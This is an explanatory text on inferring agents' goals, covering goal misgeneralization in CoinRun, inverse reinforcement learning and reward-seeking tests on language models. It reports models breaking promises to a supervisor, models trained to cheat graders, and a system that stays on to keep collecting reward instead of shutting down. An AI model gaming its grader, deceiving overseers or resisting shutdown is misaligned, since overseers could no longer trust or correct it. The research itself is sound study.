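The best-known tests of this kind used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

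The reward was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions and the same score. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

"Go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, so the researchers tested that explanation by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right".

The training algorithm used one output of the agent's network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and in a test with 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. An investigator who relied on these estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was after the wall.

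In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. To test whether the delivery agent responds to the guard's appearance or to the protection, an investigator could put the guard's uniform on a statue and have a guard in ordinary clothes provide the protection.

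In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

More varied training reduced the problem, but the amount of variety needed differed between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers varied that location over a fairly large area. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue them elsewhere too. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different method learned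 the right goal by continuing to train on the new levels, without receiving reward information from them. Unlike the permeable wall, which helped explain the existing agent, these methods train a better one.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Instead of running these experiments, the investigator could try to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with the environment and a policy, assumes that the policy is the best one for some reward, and tries to find that reward.

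More than one reward function can generally explain an agent's behaviour, for reasons that *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is equally good, including the one observed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. More seriously, two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed but different behaviour elsewhere.

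The next table shows four different agents that behave the same way in the guard example. Each receives 10 for a delivery, waits while the attacker is present, and leaves once he has gone. The numbers for the risk-averse agent are average returns over its worst quarter of episodes, and the numbers for the others are average returns over all episodes.

| Agent | Discount factor | Value of waiting | Value of setting out | Sets out if the attacker's chance of leaving is below |
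|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.95 | 7.46 | 4.62 | about 5.5% |
| Risk-averse | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0 | no level above zero |
| Risk-neutral, with a bonus of 0.1 per step survived | 0.8 | 3.57 | 3.44 | about 23% |
| Risk-neutral, with a penalty of 1 for injury | 0.8 | 3.20 | 2.87 | about 20% |

Only the last agent has a reward term for injury. The first is patient, the second is risk-averse, and the third is rewarded for staying alive. An observer who assumed that the first agent was risk-neutral and had a discount factor of 0.8 would have to add a bonus or a penalty to its inferred reward to explain why it waits, and might report that the reward includes a concern for safety.

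Changing the chance that the attacker leaves on each step can separate the four candidates in the table, if each agent learns the best policy for the new chance. At 22%, the agent with the bonus sets out at once and the one with the penalty still waits. At 15%, both set out. At 4%, only the risk-averse agent waits. This test works because the table has only four candidates. Other combinations of reward, patience and attitude to risk could also fit all of these results.

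Research on inferring an agent's objectives from its behavior reaches similar conclusions. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) notes that most studies assume a risk-neutral agent. It models risk aversion explicitly and, to make it identifiable, assumes that the agent's true risk aversion is in a finite set of candidates.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that an agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to an arbitrary choice of how valuable each state is. The same freedom makes potential-based shaping harmless. But shaping terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.95 generally do not cancel at 0.8. For a class of problems with quadratic rewards, the paper shows that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors determines that reward, apart from a constant.

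A reward inferred from one agent may also be a poor guide to what another should do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general version of this for agents that discount the future in different ways. In the guard example, a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.95 waits whether or not its reward includes a penalty of 1 for injury, so its behaviour does not reveal the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.8, whether a risk-neutral agent waits depends on the penalty. If someone inferred a reward from the patient agent and gave it to the impatient one, the impatient agent might or might not wait.

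### When a reward treats a means as an end

People can also confuse using protection with being rewarded for it before training, while they are building the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the effects of rewarding a state that is useful only as a step towards something else.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

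Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent trains on a slightly wrong reward, which gives 5 for the intermediate state because people know it leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying in that state forever earns 5 per step, while making round trips earns only 105 / 102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

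People can cause the confusion without writing any bonus. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from people's choices between short clips. Their method assumes that each choice reflects only the rewards within the clips, but a person may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen after it. For example, someone might choose a clip of the agent beside the guard over a clip of the agent in the open because a delivery now looks more likely. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single moves this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward matches each state's future value instead of its true reward, apart from a constant.

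A small amount of this is enough to stop deliveries in the guard example. Suppose the learned reward adds 6% of each state's value to the true reward. With the attacker gone, standing beside the guard has a value of 9.03, so each step there earns 0.54, and an unlimited stay is worth 10.83 after discounting. Crossing is worth 10.65, including the extra rewards on the way, so the agent stays beside the guard even though nobody wrote down a survival bonus. An investigator who read only the designers' description of the task would find no reason for this behavior.

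The best real example comes from an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The agent trained on a reward learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. This fits the explanation well, but Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state example, and they say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

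They also describe how a mistake in a learned reward could produce an agent that protects itself as an end. If people want a system to shut down, the learned reward may be given for steps towards shutting down, and the system could then stay on to keep collecting it. In the instrumental argument, by contrast, an agent protects itself because doing so is useful for almost any goal.

### Testing whether a language model pursues reward

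The delivery agent has no information about how its designers score it, but a language model may have a lot, because it has read about how developers train such models. A program called the grader scores the model's answers, and the model could therefore learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. They point out that a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

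Their test separates the two by changing what the model believes. The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. They used another language model to expand each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles. They fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

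In early trials, they changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. To remove that ambiguity, they gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because doing so might let a model recognise the test. In one of their examples, a model chose what users wanted because it expected a grader to reward that choice.

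The main measure compares the log-odds of a behaviour in the two copies:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the rate of the behaviour when the documents say the grader wants it, and q is the rate when they say the other party wants it and the grader wants the opposite. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome this. Changes in the gap are therefore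 easier to interpret than its absolute size.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

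Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
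| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so its good behaviour in that condition is weak evidence of what it would do under a different grader. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the particular cheats, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few tricks.

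This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning because it compares behaviour under two opposite conditions. The main weakness is that fine-tuning produces a new model, and the documents may have changed other things about it besides its beliefs about the grader. The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents, and found none that accounted for it. Still, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

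### What "the agent prefers safety" may mean

Suppose the delivery agent follows the guard, uses walls, leaves sleeping guards and sets out when there is no attacker, and so passes every test in the first row of the table of explanations. Whether it prefers safety still depends on what we mean by "prefer".

When we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the beliefs and desires that would make sense in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. People do this when they expect a chess program to protect its queen, without knowing how the program works. Dennett thinks that if such predictions reliably succeed, nothing more is needed to properly attribute beliefs and desires to the system.

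The case for this view is strong here because a single explanation, "It wants to deliver the parcel and avoids whatever would stop it," predicts what the agent will do in all four changed rooms, while an explanation based on habits needs a separate rule for each room.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small grid world by calculating how well an agent's path fit the pursuit of some goal and how well it fit a fixed rule. When an agent went to where its goal used to be, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was above 99.9%. When an agent merely got stuck, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and researchers must list the possible goals in advance.

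Different preferences can predict the same behaviour, which is a problem for the intentional stance. The four agents in the earlier table are equally predictable in the original room, but only one has a reward that penalises injury. Someone who takes the stance can reply that the agents have different preferences only if they would act differently somewhere, so we should test them in more rooms.

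#### Waiting in order to avoid injury

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a causal definition of intention, which requires more than successful prediction. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

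Under the definition, the delivery agent waits in order to avoid injury. If setting out at once were guaranteed to be safe, it would be worth 9.03, more than the 7.46 for waiting. Even if setting out kept the guard from his work for just as long as waiting does, it would still be worth only 4.62, so holding up the guard is an unintended side effect. The definition also covers outcomes that are only means to an end, so an agent can intend to stay unhurt without valuing this for its own sake.

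Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. An observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to CoinRun. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

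The two versions agree only if the agent adapts perfectly to every change. A much simpler system could pass a single test. If the investigator removes the attacker, the crossing becomes safe, but the attacker's symbol also disappears from the map, so an agent with the fixed rule "stand still while that symbol is visible" would also set out. A better test would leave the attacker in view behind a locked glass door, if the agent had already learned what such doors do.

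Ward and colleagues describe a similar problem with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. It translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make one. The added sentence may have made the model recognise the content, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm, but the definition, applied naively, implies that the model had intended to teach the user.

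#### Reward as a cause or as a goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy but does not automatically become its goal. The REINFORCE formula supports this because it uses the return only to update the policy, so a trained agent could keep waiting beside the guard even after the designers deleted the reward from the program. CoinRun also supports the argument because the agent learned to run to the right even though the coin was the only source of reward.

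On this view, anyone who says "the agent waits because it wants reward" is confusing what produced the agent's policy with what the policy contains. Saying "the agent prefers safety" may be the same mistake if training only strengthened a response to attackers.

Højmark and colleagues accept the distinction, citing Turner for the point that a model can reliably take rewarded actions without representing reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Their results show that such beliefs do affect what some models trained by reinforcement learning do. Turner's argument is a reason not to assume that reward becomes the goal, but it doesn't rule out that this sometimes happens.

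#### Whether a simpler explanation would do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns against reading too much into behaviour. It compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers reported impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

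Summerfield and colleagues object to anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and the use of words such as "pretend" or "willing" when the results do not justify them. They also suggest repeating an experiment that uses a menacing story with a harmless one. For example, a model that wavers between contradictory instructions about shutting down might waver in the same way when choosing between two desserts.

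The guard example is easy to make harmless. The attacker becomes a gust of wind that may blow the parcel away, and the guard becomes a porch. Every probability and return stays the same, so the agent still waits, but few people would then describe it as afraid. The treasure experiment with language models would also benefit from a version in which the obstacle ends the task without killing anyone.

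Their warning leaves room for explanations that use more mental terms. If an agent passes all the tests in the first row, a single goal may be a simpler explanation than a collection of unrelated habits. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers need better evidence for scheming, not that scheming is impossible. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues partly meets that need by using opposite conditions, counts, and models whose training goals were known in advance.

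### Which test bears on which dispute

These positions often concern different questions, so one experiment will not decide between them.

| Question | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does attributing a goal predict more than a list of habits? | Run the fixed policy in rooms with moved guards, walls and sleeping guards |
| Does the agent wait in order to avoid injury? | Make the crossing safe while leaving the attacker in view |
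| Does the agent act on beliefs about reward? | Change those beliefs and keep the task the same |
| Would a simpler explanation do? | Use a motionless dummy, a harmless story and a count over many runs |
| Did the stated objective make waiting worthwhile? | Change the reward or discount factor and train again |

It is harder to tell whether the agent values safety itself or only as a way of delivering parcels. One test is how much delivery it will give up to avoid injury. The original agent stops waiting when the attacker's chance of leaving falls below about 5.5% per step. If it were also given a penalty of 1 for injury, it would keep waiting until that chance fell below about 4.5%. So at a 5% chance, an agent that cared only about deliveries would set out, and one that also cared about injury would wait.

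Designers are better placed to use this test than someone studying a person or an animal, because they know the discount factor and whether the training objective was risk-neutral. However, the two choices are close in value. At 5%, waiting is worth 4.40, while setting out is worth 4.62 without the penalty and 4.15 with it, so an agent whose training stopped slightly short of the best policy could make either choice under either reward.
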